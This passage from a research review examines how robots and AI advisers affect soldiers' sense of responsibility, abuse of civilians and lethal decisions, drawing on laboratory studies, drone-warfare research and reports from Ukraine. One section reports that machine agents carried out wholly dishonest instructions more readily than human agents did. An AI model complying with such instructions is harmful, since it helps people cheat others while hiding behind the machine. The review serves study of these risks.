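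The experimenter ordered 30 shocks, but intermediaries passed on about 25 on average because ten of the 40 volunteers sometimes refused, to spare the victim. A machine in the intermediary's place would have passed on all 30.

For the second study, 48 new volunteers wore caps that recorded their brain's electrical activity and guessed the delay between giving the order and hearing a tone. The sense of agency did not differ between commanders and intermediaries, whoever carried out the order. A Bayesian analysis, which weighs the evidence for a difference against the evidence for none, favoured no difference by about 28 to 1. All three jobs could have produced an equally weak sense of agency, because nobody in the study pressed the shock button directly. The earlier paper *Only giving orders?* (Caspar, Cleeremans and Haggard, 2018) supports that reading, because it found that people felt less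 agency when they commanded someone else than when they freely pressed the button themselves.

The robot did affect the P3, an electrical brain response that appears about a third of a second after an event and is larger when people see someone in pain. The difference in P3 between shock and no-shock trials was 8.5 microvolts for commanders of the robot, 5.1 for commanders of a person and 5.4 for intermediaries. Felt responsibility was also highest among commanders of the robot, at 86 per cent, compared with 76 per cent for commanders of a person and 56 per cent for intermediaries. Caspar and colleagues argued that commanders can shift some responsibility onto a human subordinate but not onto a robot, which has no intentions, and so respond more to the victim's pain when commanding a robot.

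A third study, with 31 people, tested whether the brain was simply reacting to the twitch. Both of the victim's hands twitched, but only one shock hurt. The P3 still differed between painful and painless shocks. It was also larger in people who decided for themselves than in people who relayed orders, with a device carrying out the order in both cases.

The result is only partly reassuring about remote-controlled weapons. In both studies, volunteers ordered the same number of shocks through the device as through the person, so any extra responsibility they felt did not spare the victims. The size of the P3 was not clearly related to the number of shocks people ordered either. People who rated themselves as more responsible did order fewer shocks, but their ratings accounted for only about 15 per cent of the variation. Some of those who had ordered many shocks may have played down their responsibility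 afterwards to excuse themselves.

Above all, the device only pressed the button the commander had chosen. It resembled a teleoperated machine gun, like those of Ukraine's NC13 unit, rather than a machine teammate. Someone who fires such a gun may feel at least as responsible as a sergeant who orders a rifleman to shoot. The experiment provides little evidence about how responsible people feel when a machine picks its own target.

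### Deciding with an AI's help

Salatino, Prével and colleagues (2023), at the same Belgian academy, came closer to testing a machine that takes part in the decision. In *Fire! Do Not Fire!*, they asked 31 third- and fourth-year cadets to play drone operators. A radar-like grid showed 100 groups of ten allied soldiers and sometimes one enemy. An enemy left alone would kill five allies. An attack would kill the enemy but might also kill 10, 20 or 30 allies nearby, with a probability of between 10 and 50 per cent that depended on how close they were.

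For example, with 20 allies at risk and a 10 per cent chance of hitting them, an attack would kill two allies on average, fewer than the five who would die if the cadet held fire. With 30 allies and a 50 per cent chance, it would kill 15. These were the morally difficult trials. In the two easy kinds of trial, either no allies stood near the enemy or there was no enemy.

The cadets did one block of trials with only the danger zone marked on the grid, one with a coloured risk scale added, and one in which the system recommended whether to attack. After each block they rated their responsibility for their decisions from −100 to 100. The average rating was 84 with only the marked zone, 72 with the risk scale and 59 with the recommendation. The difference between 72 and 59 could be due to chance, but both were clearly below 84.

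By contrast, the system's help made no difference to the cadets' guesses about time. The researchers had expected more help to weaken the sense of agency, as it had in an earlier flight-simulator experiment by Bruno Berberian and colleagues. Help also didn't significantly change how often the cadets attacked in the difficult trials, which was 54 per cent overall. But the attack rate could hardly have revealed the system's influence. The expected losses favoured attacking in seven of the fifteen difficult situations and holding fire in seven, with one tie, so a cadet who did the sums alone would also have attacked about half the time.

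In *Influence of AI behavior on human moral decisions, agency, and responsibility*, Salatino, Prével and colleagues (2025) then compared an "aggressive" AI with a "conservative" one. Cadets again acted as drone operators, working with each AI and without any, and faced one morally difficult kind of trial and two easy kinds. The AI's input influenced their choices in the difficult trials, and they felt less responsible with either AI than without one. The drop with the conservative AI suggests that cadets weren't just looking for an excuse to attack, since a cautious adviser would have been little use for that.

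In the later experiment, the indirect measure, which relies on time guesses, showed a stronger sense of agency in the difficult trials than in the easy ones. The pilot had shown the reverse, with the same kind of task and cadets from the same academy. Until someone explains this difference, the time guesses are weak evidence of how an AI affects the sense of agency in moral decisions. Felt responsibility fell in both experiments.

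Reported responsibility also fell with AI in a follow-up on time pressure, *The Impact of Time Constraints on Moral Decision-Making During Human-AI Interaction* (Salatino, Prével and colleagues, 2025). The 36 cadets and officers had either 15 seconds or 4 seconds to decide whether to attack. In the difficult trials, attacking now endangered civilians or infrastructure, while holding fire could cost allied lives. Participants saw a picture of the outcome and then rated their responsibility. The average rating was 75 without AI and 69 with it. It was 73 when they had 15 seconds and 71 when they had 4, and the effect of time pressure was clearest in the difficult trials.

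The researchers expected hurried participants to rely on the AI and decide differently, but only the type of trial clearly affected how often participants attacked. They attacked in 60 per cent of the difficult trials. The analysis measured how often people attacked, not how often they followed the AI's advice, so it could have missed some over-reliance.

*Split-Second Decisions* gave cadets and officers a similar task in which some of the AI's suggestions were obviously wrong. Participants felt less responsible when they worked with the AI, particularly when hurried, but they seemed to readjust when it made a mistake. This is reassuring about obvious errors, but in war many errors are discovered only after the strike.

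### A partner that could have acted

An adviser leaves the action to the human, but a machine teammate might also act, and the person beside it knows this even when it does nothing. Ciardo, Beyer and colleagues (2020), in *Attribution of intentional agency towards robots reduces one's own sense of agency*, studied this with a game. Thirty civilian volunteers watched a balloon swell towards a pin on a screen. They lost points for stopping it, and fewer the later they stopped it, but they lost far more if it burst. In some rounds they played alone. In others a small toy robot called Cozmo could also stop the balloon, in which case the volunteer lost no points.

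After each round, the volunteers rated how much control they had felt over the result, from 1 to 8. In rounds where they had stopped the balloon themselves, the average was 6.50 when they played alone and 6.23 when the robot could have acted. They had lost slightly fewer points with the robot there, so worse results can't explain the lower ratings.

Another 30 volunteers played against an old air pump that sometimes broke down before the balloon burst. They rated their control at 5.72 with the faulty pump and 5.82 with a reliable one, a difference that could be due to chance. In a third experiment, people's sense of control fell by a similar amount beside the robot and beside another person. Ciardo and colleagues concluded that the drop depends on whether people see the other party as having intentions.

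One explanation for why people may feel less in control when a machine shares a task comes from research on human partners. When people know that someone else might act, they think about what that person will do, which interferes with planning their own action. Beyer, Sidarus and colleagues (2018), in *Losing Control in Social Situations*, found that a human co-player's presence reduced the sense of control by the same amount whether people lost many points or few, so participants were not simply blaming the partner for bad results. If this explanation is right, a soldier who fires beside an armed robot might feel a little less in control of the shot from the moment of deciding, even if the robot never fires.

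The effect was small, about a quarter of a point, and the people who played with the robot were not the same people who played with the pump. Besides lacking intentions, the pump didn't wake up, move to its place or tap a cube as the robot did. Losing points in a game is also very different from shooting someone.

People who see a robot as having intentions can also extend their sense of agency to its actions. Roselli, Ciardo and colleagues (2022), in *Human-likeness and attribution of intentionality predict vicarious sense of agency*, found that people felt some agency over the actions of iCub, a humanoid robot, and that this feeling was stronger in those more inclined to see robots as having intentions. Navare, Ciardo and colleagues (2024), in *When performing actions with robots*, reported that people's sense of acting jointly with a robot also depends on seeing it as intentional. A soldier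 who regards a machine as a real teammate might therefore feel less responsible for their own shots and more responsible for the machine's. Nobody has measured both effects in the same people.

Working behind a machine can also reduce people's attention without their noticing. In *Lean back or lean in?* (Cymek, Truckenbrodt and Onnasch, 2023), 42 people searched images of circuit boards for manufacturing defects. Half worked alone, and half received boards that a fairly reliable robot had already checked and marked. Both groups looked over almost all of each board, took about as long and rated their own effort about the same. But of the defects the robot had missed, people who followed it found 3.3 on average, while people working alone found 4.2. Those who followed the robot seem to have looked at the boards without paying full attention.

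A questionnaire on responsibility would probably miss this kind of lapse, because people who believe they tried as hard as ever have no reason to report feeling less responsible. A soldier on watch beside a robot with good sensors faces a similar temptation to look without paying attention.

### Letting a machine do the dishonest part

Some people may want to feel less responsible, and using a machine can make that easier. In a 2025 paper in *Nature*, Nils Köbis, Iyad Rahwan and colleagues paid people according to the die rolls they reported, so they could earn more by lying. About 95 per cent were honest when they reported the rolls themselves. In other versions a machine did the reporting, and people instructed it by writing explicit rules, giving it examples to learn from or setting a dial somewhere between accuracy and profit. Fewer than one in five of those who used the dial stayed honest.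 The research included 13 experiments with more than 8,000 people, according to Holistic News' *AI Teaches Us to Cheat. Scientists Discover a Disturbing Mechanism*.

Someone who sets a dial towards profit doesn't have to tell the machine to lie. Cheating increased whether people chose to delegate or had to, so the increase can't be explained only by dishonest people choosing to delegate. In *Tempted to cheat?*, an interview about the work published by the Max Planck Institute for Human Development, Köbis said interfaces should make it "harder to hide behind the machine".

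The researchers also compared human and machine agents. People did not always ask machines to cheat more often than they asked humans, but machines were much more likely to carry out wholly dishonest instructions. Human agents sometimes prevented the harm by refusing, as did the volunteers who would not relay shocks.

Tontrup and Sprigman, in *Strategic Delegation of Moral Decisions to AI*, gave people $10 to divide with a stranger. They could have ChatGPT carry out the transfer, although this took much longer. About 35 per cent did so, and they gave the stranger significantly less than the others did. Generous people were more likely to involve the AI, so the difference was not due to selfish people choosing it. Tontrup and Sprigman argue that generous people feel worse about keeping the money and so have more to gain from sharing the responsibility. People who thought the AI bore more of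 the responsibility were also more likely to use it.

The participants were all civilians playing for small sums, and there is no strong reason to think that people who lie about a die roll would shoot a prisoner. But like the participants who set the dial, an officer who tells a machine to clear a building, or chooses its confidence threshold for treating someone as a target, gives it a goal without spelling out what will happen to the people affected. Human soldiers often receive orders this general, but they can ask what the officer means.

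### Obeying, advising and deciding

*Bad machines corrupt good morals*, by Köbis, Bonnefon and Rahwan, describes how a machine can be a role model, an adviser, a partner or a delegate. Much of the apparent disagreement between the experiments comes from comparing machines in different roles. To put the ratings on a common measure, the table shows each change as a percentage of the whole scale.

| What changed | Study | Participants | Change in rating |
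|---|---|---|---|
| A device, not a person, carried out the order | Caspar and colleagues, scanner study | Civilians | +1 (could be chance) |
| A device, not a person, carried out the order | Caspar and colleagues, electrical recordings | Civilians | +11 |
| The volunteer relayed an order instead of deciding | Caspar and colleagues, both studies | Civilians | −25 and −20 |
| A system showed the risk | Salatino and colleagues, pilot | Cadets | −6 |
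| A system recommended a decision | Salatino and colleagues, pilot | Cadets | −13 |
| An AI gave advice | Salatino and colleagues, time-pressure experiment | Cadets and officers | −3 |
| A robot could have acted | Ciardo and colleagues, first experiment | Civilians | −4 (rating of control) |

Taking an order from a human lowered people's sense of responsibility more than working with any of the machines did, though the comparison is rough because the experiments used different questions and different people. An AI's recommendation will often reach a private as an order from a superior who has accepted it. The order may then do more than the AI to make the private feel that the decision was someone else's.

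A machine's freedom to decide explains part of the pattern. People did not feel less responsible when the machine could only obey, and they behaved worst when they could let it work out for itself that it should lie. How people see the machine also seems to matter, since the Cozmo robot reduced people's sense of control and a faulty pump did not.

Neither idea explains why a coloured risk scale made cadets feel less responsible. The scale made no decisions and hardly looked like a teammate. Perhaps people's sense of responsibility depends partly on how much thought they put into a decision, and the scale left the cadets with less arithmetic to do. That would also fit the lower ratings from participants who had only four seconds to think.

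The experiments also differed in what people saw of the harm. Caspar's volunteers watched a real hand twitch and knew how the shock felt. The cadets in the pilot saw squares on a grid, and the people who cheated at dice had no visible victim. In the 1960s, the psychologist Stanley Milgram showed that people can be less willing to cause harm when they see more of it. He told people to give what they believed were dangerous shocks. About 65 per cent went to the maximum when the victim was in another room, 40 per cent when the victim was in the same room, and 30 per cent when they had to hold the victim's hand on the shock plate.

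On this evidence, people are most likely to feel responsible when they operate a robot by remote control and watch the target through its camera, and least likely when they supervise a machine that picks a target out of their sight and reports when it has finished. But no experiment has varied both the machine's freedom and the view of the victim. An army could test this in a simulator by giving some operators a robot they control and others one that selects its own targets, and showing only half of each group the people it hits.

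## Does sending machines ahead reduce the pressures that lead to abuse?

A soldier who sends a robot ahead may feel less responsible for what it does, but is also less likely to walk into an ambush or watch a friend die. If fear and grief lead soldiers to abuse civilians and prisoners, reducing that fear and grief might prevent more abuse than a small drop in felt responsibility would cause. There are no direct comparisons of units with and without robots, so the evidence comes from surveys of soldiers at war, the history of atrocities, studies of drone crews and reports from Ukraine.

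### Arkin's argument

In *The Case for Ethical Autonomy in Unmanned Systems* (2010), the roboticist Ronald Arkin argued that autonomous robots could eventually obey the laws of war better than human soldiers. A robot doesn't need to protect itself, so a commander can have it hold fire until it is clear who is in front of it. Its designers can also leave out the anger and frustration that cloud a soldier's judgement. Arkin did not expect the robots to be perfect, but he thought the record of human soldiers was dismal.

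That is a claim about how the robot would behave, and in *Lethal Autonomous Systems and the Plight of the Non-combatant* (2013) Arkin described his own laboratory's system as a prototype tested in simulation. He wanted such robots to work as adjuncts to human soldiers in narrow situations. Arkin later gave clearing rooms and countering snipers as examples. Since humans would still be present, their behaviour matters too, and the same reasoning extends to them:

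- Soldiers commit much of their abuse because they are afraid, exhausted or want revenge for dead comrades.
- Machines that make first contact with the enemy spare the soldiers behind them some of that fear, exhaustion and loss.
- The machines don't create equally strong pressures of their own.
- Soldiers in such a unit will therefore abuse fewer people.

Arkin's evidence that emotion leads to abuse came partly from the Army's 2006 survey in Iraq. Soldiers and Marines with high levels of anger were about twice as likely to mistreat non-combatants as those with low levels, and those who had lost a member of their team reported more violations. He also cited a study of Vietnam veterans by Strayer and Ellenhorn. In that study, all the men in heavy combat had seen atrocities or had committed or abetted the murder of non-combatants, compared with a third of those in moderate combat and 8 per cent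 of those in light combat. Because these figures combine seeing a crime with taking part in one, they can't show how much heavy combat raised the likelihood that men would kill civilians.

The evidence on exhaustion comes from training. In a Norwegian experiment that Larsen published in 2001, sleep-deprived military students were ordered to fire on what they expected to be dummies. The targets turned out to be real people, and 59 per cent of the students tried to fire anyway.

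### Combat and misconduct in one brigade

The study of ethics training in Iraq contains the most careful test of the link between combat and abuse. Warner and colleagues surveyed 421 soldiers after the training, asking how often they had experienced 15 kinds of event, including ambushes, sniper fire, handling human remains and searching homes. They added the answers into a score out of 45, which averaged 11.8, and then looked for what predicted misconduct. Of these soldiers, 87 admitted insulting or cursing at non-combatants, and 28 admitted needlessly damaging property or hitting or kicking someone.

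The odds of mistreatment are the number of soldiers who did it divided by the number who did not, here 28 to 393, or about 1 to 14. Each extra point of combat exposure multiplied those odds by 1.07 and the odds of insulting non-combatants by 1.06. Both odds ratios adjust for age, sex, rank, education, earlier deployments, depression, post-traumatic stress and time spent outside the base.

The 7 per cent increase compounds with each additional point on the combat score. Soldiers who spent more than 20 hours a week outside the base averaged 19.1 points, and the others averaged 8.2. A gap of eleven points roughly doubles the odds of mistreatment, so a soldier with a 5 per cent chance of mistreating someone would have about a 10 per cent chance after that much more combat.

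Soldiers who screened positive for post-traumatic stress had about four times the odds of mistreating a non-combatant, but once the researchers adjusted for combat and the other factors, the odds ratio was 1.00, meaning no difference. The most likely explanation is that soldiers with symptoms had also seen more fighting. However, only 28 soldiers had mistreated anyone, and eight of those had screened positive. With so few cases and nine factors in the analysis, the study could easily have missed a real effect. Depression was still associated with nearly three times the odds of mistreatment after the same adjustments, though that result narrowly missed statistical significance.

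*Unethical battlefield conduct reported by soldiers serving in the Iraq War* (Wilk, Bliese and colleagues, 2013) also found little connection between post-traumatic stress and misconduct. The coefficient, a measure of the strength of the link, was 0.04 for post-traumatic stress, 0.13 for fighting, 0.14 for witnessing atrocities and 0.30 for aggression. A robot that goes first can spare a soldier some of the fighting, but it doesn't change an aggressive temperament or stop a soldier from seeing comrades commit crimes.

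### Why the correlation can't settle the matter

Soldiers who see more combat also meet more civilians, so they have more chances to mistreat them. Warner's combat score, for example, included searching homes, which gives soldiers a chance to damage property. If a robot searches a home instead, the soldiers will report doing less damage, but the family is no better off if the robot does the damage.

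Misconduct may also cause combat, since soldiers who humiliate a village give its people a reason to attack them. The soldiers answered the survey only once, so it can't show which came first. A captain who looks for fights may also care little about civilians, and the analysis did not account for each soldier's company. Soldiers willing to admit to hitting a civilian may also be more willing to describe everything else that happened to them.

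Most importantly, the study compared soldiers who happened to see more combat with those who saw less, in a brigade without machine teammates. A soldier behind a robot in a fierce battle is in a different position from one guarding a quiet base. The robot may take the sniper's bullet, but the soldier may still see the dead, face hostile residents and come across wounded children, all of which counted towards the score.

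Combat alone doesn't determine conduct either, as the improvement after the ethics training suggests. *Combat exposure and behavioral health in U.S. Army Special Forces* (Rivera, LeardMann and colleagues, 2022) covered 6,262 American soldiers who had been to Iraq or Afghanistan. About 85 per cent of both the ordinary infantrymen and the special forces personnel had fought, but 9.0 per cent of the infantrymen said they had been directly responsible for a non-combatant's death, compared with 4.9 per cent of the special forces. The gap doesn't measure discipline, because the question did not separate crimes from accidents and the two groups had different missions, but it shows that groups with similar exposure to fighting can differ in how many of their members report killing civilians.

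### Atrocities without fear

The Haditha killings, which followed a Marine's death, fit Arkin's account. The massacre at Józefów and the Australian killings in Afghanistan do not, because none of those killings happened in the heat of battle. Arkin also included pleasure in killing and pressure for a high body count among the causes of war crimes. *Combat high or traumatic stress* links violent offending with an appetite for violence but not with symptoms of trauma. Sending a robot ahead to make a village safer to enter will not reduce a soldier's enjoyment of violence.

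Renic and Schwarz went further in *Crimes of Dispassion* (2023), arguing that removing passion from killing can itself make atrocity easier. Their examples include the Second Boer War, in which British forces swept the country for guerrillas as if on a sporting shoot and counted a weekly "bag" of people killed, captured and wounded. They also include the American war in Vietnam, where commanders measured progress by the number of enemy dead, and soldiers often treated anyone in loose black clothes as a possible fighter.

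Renic and Schwarz used three concepts from the psychologist Herbert Kelman to explain how such systems weaken restraint. Authorisation means that someone in authority orders or tolerates the violence, so those who carry it out stop judging it for themselves. Routinisation breaks the killing into procedures that leave few moments to question it. Dehumanisation strips the victims of the status that would normally protect them.

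Renic and Schwarz argued that autonomous weapons would strengthen three pressures that lead to abuse. In their view, a machine's judgement carries authority because the machine seems superior, its speed leaves little time for doubt, and its software recognises people only as patterns of data. Soldiers are often unsure who is an enemy, and Renic and Schwarz think this uncertainty is valuable because it gives a human a reason to stop.

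They did not equate these weapons with genocide or claim that human soldiers reliably prevent wrongdoing, and humans carried out all the killing in their historical cases. Their argument is stronger against machines that choose targets than against a remote-controlled robot that approaches a trench ahead of the infantry. The philosopher Robert Sparrow argued in *Robots and Respect* that letting machines kill may be wrong in itself, an objection that could hold even if the machines reduced abuse.

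The massacre at My Lai in Vietnam supports both accounts. On 16 March 1968 an American company killed between 347 and 504 villagers without meeting resistance. Mines and booby traps had killed and wounded men in the company over the preceding weeks, and its soldiers were angry. But they also believed they had orders to treat everyone in the village as the enemy. The Army at first reported 128 enemy dead, although the company had captured only three weapons. Robots that cleared the mines might have spared the company much of its grief, but they would not have changed the orders or the pressure to report a high count. Hugh Thompson, a helicopter pilot, did the most to limit the killing when he saw it and landed between the soldiers and some of the villagers.

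*Lethal Autonomous Weapons and the Rise of Violence without Moral Restraints* (Güneysu, 2026) applies Kelman's concepts to soldiers who work with autonomous weapons. After a series of successes, soldiers may come to treat the machine like a seasoned veteran, follow its suggestions without checking them, and see the dead as numbers in a log. Güneysu, a legal scholar, fears a gradual "moral deskilling". He draws on the philosopher Shannon Vallor's view that soldiers learn restraint by practising it and will lose the skill if a machine makes the hard decisions.

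For a mixed unit, the most serious objection to Arkin is probably that soldiers may get no practice at judging threats. A private whose robot always makes first contact may never have to decide whether a man running across a field is a threat. If the robot breaks down, the private may have to make that decision for the first time.

However, the evidence for deskilling comes mostly from civilian work such as nursing. Güneysu acknowledged critics who consider Vallor's claim speculative or expect soldiers to acquire different skills instead. He also pointed to American "signature strikes", in which drones attacked people whose behaviour resembled that of terrorists. These strikes sometimes killed wedding guests, which shows the danger of judging people by patterns. But humans decided on the strikes, so the errors don't show that working with machines had eroded anyone's restraint.

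### Killing from a distance

Armed drones are the longest-running case of soldiers killing while a machine takes the risk. Bandura (2017), in *Disengaging morality from robotic war*, applied his theory of moral disengagement to drones. He described how people play down killing with euphemisms, compare it favourably with something worse, and shift or spread the responsibility. Remote crews seem well placed to do all of this, since they work in teams, follow orders and can say that a bomber would have killed more people.

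Lee (2017), in *Drone crews and moral engagement*, found Bandura's insights important but objected that he had assumed a narrow and illegitimate use of force by American drones. Crews from other countries use the same weapons in recognised conflicts under the laws of war. Bandura (2017), in *Moral disengagement revisited*, answered that he had not questioned the legitimacy of drone warfare. Soldiers can be morally committed to a mission and still disengage from the killing it requires. If so, a crew's sincere belief in its cause is weak evidence of how it regards the people on the screen.

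According to an American intelligence source cited by Renic and Schwarz, analysts hunting suspects by drone stopped using a target's name and called the person a "selector", the term for a piece of identifying data such as a phone number. Barack Obama said that "the machinery of it started becoming too easy". But Renic and Schwarz noted that this dehumanisation occurred mainly among policymakers, and that many accounts describe crews as intimately involved with the people they watched and strained by killing them.

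Operating aircraft remotely has not protected crews from distress. In a 2013 study, Jean Otto and Bryant Webber compared 709 pilots of remote aircraft in the US Air Force with 5,256 pilots of crewed aircraft and found similar rates of mental health diagnoses after allowing for differences such as age and deployments. Wayne Chappelle and colleagues reported in 2014 that 4.3 per cent of the 1,084 American drone operators they surveyed had serious symptoms of post-traumatic stress. In Warner's brigade, 10 per cent screened positive, but the comparison is rough because the groups lived and served in such different conditions.

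Enemark's *Drones, Risk, and Moral Injury* considers whether killing by drone can cause moral injury, the lasting harm people suffer when they do or witness something that violates their moral code. Alexander's *Conscientious Centaurs* (2025) extends the idea to autonomous weapons, including a robot serving as an infantry squad's "point man". Commanders often feel responsible for what their Marines do out of sight, and Alexander thinks soldiers could feel the same about a robot. The argument is theoretical, but it fits the finding that people who see a robot as having intentions can feel some agency over its actions.

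Distress shows that crews have not become indifferent, but it doesn't measure restraint. Pilots may suffer for years after obeying an order to fire on a doubtful target, and may feel little distress after refusing such an order. To learn whether distance makes crews more or less careful, researchers would need to know what the crews saw before each strike and how often they chose not to fire.

### What the war in Ukraine has documented

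Ukraine has published instructions for surrendering to a drone since late 2022. In May 2023 a Russian soldier in a trench near Bakhmut signalled to a drone that he wanted to live. The Wall Street Journal reported that the Ukrainians dropped him a note telling him to follow the drone, and he reached their lines alive. In July 2025 Ukraine's Third Assault Brigade announced that it had taken prisoners using only drones and ground robots. By its account, one robot blew up part of a dugout, and the men inside surrendered as another approached.

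These cases fit Arkin's reasoning. An infantryman who accepts a surrender has to worry about a hidden grenade, whereas a drone operator can wait. But it is only an inference that safety made the operators more merciful. Armies publicise the surrenders they accept, prisoners are valuable for exchanges, and nobody has published a count of soldiers killed while trying to surrender to a drone.

Ukraine also rewards its drone units for recorded hits. Units submit video, receive points and spend them on equipment in an online store. According to press reports in late 2025, a unit earned 12 points for killing an infantryman, double the earlier figure, and 120 for using a drone to capture one. At those rates, a unit that cared only about points would try for a capture whenever the chance of success exceeded one in ten.

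The scheme resembles the Vietnam body count because it turns deaths into a score, but it gives capture a much higher value and requires evidence that others can check. Such scores give operators no credit for letting doubtful targets go. It is unknown whether the scheme has made Ukrainian units more or less careful.

The worst documented conduct is that of Russian drone operators in Ukraine's Kherson province. In May 2025 the United Nations commission of inquiry on Ukraine reported that they had been attacking civilians along the Dnipro river since July 2024, killing almost 150 people and injuring hundreds. The operators used live video to follow people who were walking, cycling or driving, and also struck ambulances. The commission concluded that the attacks amounted to the crime against humanity of murder. Russia denies targeting civilians.

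The Kherson attacks show that watching a victim closely through a camera, from relative safety, is not enough to produce restraint. In the laboratory, people felt most responsible when they controlled a device and saw the harm, but the experimenters had not taught them to regard the victim as an enemy. The commission found that the attacks were widespread, systematic and part of an organised policy, so the attacks are better evidence of what Russian commanders wanted than of how the same operators would have behaved under orders to spare civilians. Anger over dead comrades may have contributed, but nobody has surveyed the operators.

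### Which pressures change

Sending machines ahead seems most likely to reduce the desire for revenge, because soldiers have little reason to avenge a robot they regard as expendable. Fear at the moment of decision should also fall, at least for soldiers who are out of enemy range, though many drone operators near the front are not. The effect on exhaustion is harder to predict, because robots also create work.

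Machines also add pressures. They distance soldiers from the people they harm, give them less practice at holding fire, and produce counts that commanders can reward. They may also put so few friendly lives at risk that a unit carries out more operations. If robots halved the chance of abuse on each mission but allowed three times as many missions, total abuse would rise by half. Sending machines ahead also doesn't change leaders' attitudes. In a 2013 study of American soldiers in Iraq, Sean Hannah and colleagues found that abusive leadership was linked to more mistreatment of non-combatants.

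An army rarely has enough robots for everyone at first, so it could choose by lot which platoons receive them immediately and which wait a year. It could then compare the two groups' losses, missions and treatment of civilians to find out how these pressures balance. In Warner's trained brigade, 6.7 per cent of soldiers admitted mistreating a non-combatant. Researchers would need about 660 soldiers in each group for an 80 per cent chance of detecting a fall to half that level. In practice they would need more, because soldiers in the same platoon tend to behave alike.

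Researchers would have to interview residents and former prisoners as well as soldiers, since a soldier may not know what a robot did inside a house. Drone and robot video could show what share of people trying to surrender reached captivity alive, a figure that is missing for Ukraine.

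## Do machine advisers make soldiers more or less careful of civilians?

An AI adviser can affect how soldiers treat civilians even when it is far from the fighting. Civilians' safety depends on how good its advice is and how readily soldiers accept bad advice. The evidence comes from cadets and civilians making choices in hypothetical scenarios. No study seems to have compared soldiers who had such an adviser in war with soldiers who did not.

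### Three months with a robot

Most experiments on machine advice last an hour or less. In *Robots in the moral loop* (2025), Tossell, Kuennen and colleagues gave 62 American cadets, with an average age of 19, three months to get used to an adviser. The cadets ran simulated operations in a mock command centre as part of a course in military strategy. Their advisers helped them gather intelligence, check targets and analyse threats. The researchers randomly assigned 21 cadets to a human adviser and 41 to a humanoid robot.

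At the end, each cadet read about an imaginary war in which millions of people would die and chose one of five outcomes.

| Option | Who dies | Approximate total deaths |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | All the soldiers and no civilians | 6 million |
| 2 | Most of the soldiers and a minority of the civilians | 6 million |
| 3 | Soldiers and civilians in balanced numbers | 5 million |
| 4 | Most of the civilians and a minority of the soldiers | 5 million |
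| 5 | All the civilians and no soldiers | 4 million |

Option 5 causes the fewest total deaths but kills every civilian, while option 1 causes the fewest civilian deaths. The cadets first chose without advice. They chose again after a written message from their adviser recommended keeping total deaths as low as possible, and a third time after the same adviser recommended keeping civilian deaths as low as possible.

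Before any advice, 61 per cent of the cadets chose one of the three compromises, and the median choice was option 2. After a short message advising them to minimise total deaths, 30 cadets (48 per cent) changed their answer, mostly towards accepting more civilian deaths, and the median moved to option 3. Of the 41 cadets advised by the robot, 20 changed their answer, almost exactly the same proportion as the 10 of 21 advised by the human.

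The advice to spare civilians had an even stronger effect. Of the 30 cadets who had changed their answer, 28 changed it again, and a few others changed theirs for the first time. Every change at this stage was towards fewer civilian deaths. About 32 per cent of all the cadets ended more protective of civilians than they had begun, and only one ended less protective.

Many cadets doubted that a machine could judge right and wrong. "He is a computer program and does not know moral correctness," one wrote of the robot. These doubts did not make the robot less persuasive overall, perhaps because the cadets judged the argument rather than the adviser. Another cadet accepted the case for fewer deaths but did not choose option 5, because killing only civilians "would make me a monster". The human adviser did not command much respect either, as one cadet called him an idiot and another could not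 remember who he was.

The study can't show that advice makes cadets more careful in the end. The advice to spare civilians always came last, and if the order had been reversed, the cadets might have ended less protective than they began. The study also had no group that chose three times without advice. Some cadets may have changed their answer because the researchers asked them again, or because an adviser that reverses itself makes it obvious that the study is about changing one's mind.

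The comparison between the robot and human advisers is also weak. Only 21 cadets had a human adviser, so the true difference in the share of people each adviser swayed could be as large as about 25 percentage points in either direction. Because the final advice arrived in writing, the robot's face and voice played no part in delivering it.

The dilemma was very different from the decisions a platoon commander makes. The soldiers who would die were an anonymous group, so a cadet who wrote that soldiers had signed up to fight was not choosing to sacrifice friends. Loyalty to a squad might make real soldiers less generous towards civilians and quicker to accept a machine's argument for saving soldiers.

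### An adviser that was guessing

Soldiers more often have to decide a question of fact, such as whether the man on the roof is a fighter, than choose between values as Tossell's cadets did. Holbrook, Holman and colleagues (2024), in *Overtrust in AI Recommendations About Whether or Not to Kill*, examined what people do when they are unsure of their answer to such a question and a machine contradicts them.

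Participants played drone operators on 12 missions. On each mission they saw eight aerial photographs for 650 milliseconds each, all marked with a symbol for either enemies or civilian allies. One photograph then reappeared without its symbol, and they chose from memory which symbol it had carried. A robot gave its answer, they chose again, and then they either fired a missile or withdrew. Beforehand, the researchers had shown them pictures of children and of the damage done by a drone strike so that they would take the task seriously. The robot's introduction warned that it could be wrong, but its answers were in fact random, because the researchers had programmed it to contradict participants half the time, whether or not their answers were right.

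In a laboratory experiment, 135 students reversed their identification in 58.3 per cent of the cases where a robot contradicted them, and their decision about whether to kill in 61.9 per cent. In an online experiment with 423 American adults, the figures were 67.3 and 66.7 per cent. People almost never changed an answer that the robot had agreed with.

The robot's guesses made people much less accurate. The students' first answers were right 72.1 per cent of the time, but when the robot contradicted them, only 53.8 per cent of their final answers were right. Online, accuracy fell from 65.0 to 41.3 per cent, below the 50 per cent expected by chance.

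How human the robot seemed made little difference. In the laboratory, half the students faced a life-sized humanoid with a moving face and arms, and the others saw the same robot projected on a screen. Both versions had the same influence. Online, people reversed 67.9 per cent of their identifications when advised by an animated humanoid, 68.9 per cent when advised by a machine with cameras and the same talkative manner, and 65.1 per cent when that machine answered in a text box. Even the humanoid averaged only 2.6 out of 5 for human likeness. Perceived intelligence mattered more, since people who rated the robot as more intelligent changed their answers more often. An army therefore can't prevent overtrust just by making its advisers look like machines.

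It was reasonable, however, for the participants to defer to the robot, since they didn't know it was guessing. They believed it could process images of this kind, their average confidence in their first answers was only about 55 out of 100 in both experiments, and nobody told them afterwards whether they had been right. The experiments show the danger of giving soldiers an adviser that nobody has properly tested more than they show that people are gullible. Soldiers who fire from a distance often don't learn who they killed, so they may have no better chance than the participants of noticing that their adviser is unreliable.

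One result favours civilians. In both experiments, people were less willing to change their minds after judging that they had seen civilians than after judging that they had seen enemies, so advice to hold fire was more persuasive than advice to shoot. Holbrook and colleagues attributed this to a reluctance to kill, even in a simulation. But the players were in no physical danger. A soldier who mistakes a fighter for a civilian may be killed, which could make advice to shoot more persuasive in combat.

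### Cadets who could check the answer

All of Holbrook's participants were civilians. Kahn, Horowitz and Samotin (2026), in *What is Human in Judgment?*, found much less deference among cadets at West Point, the US Army's academy. The 236 cadets had seven or ten seconds to judge from the shape of an aircraft's wings and tail whether it was friendly or hostile. They then received advice, supposedly from either an AI or a human analyst, and could change their answer. The researchers compared them with 702 civilians of similar age and education from nine countries.

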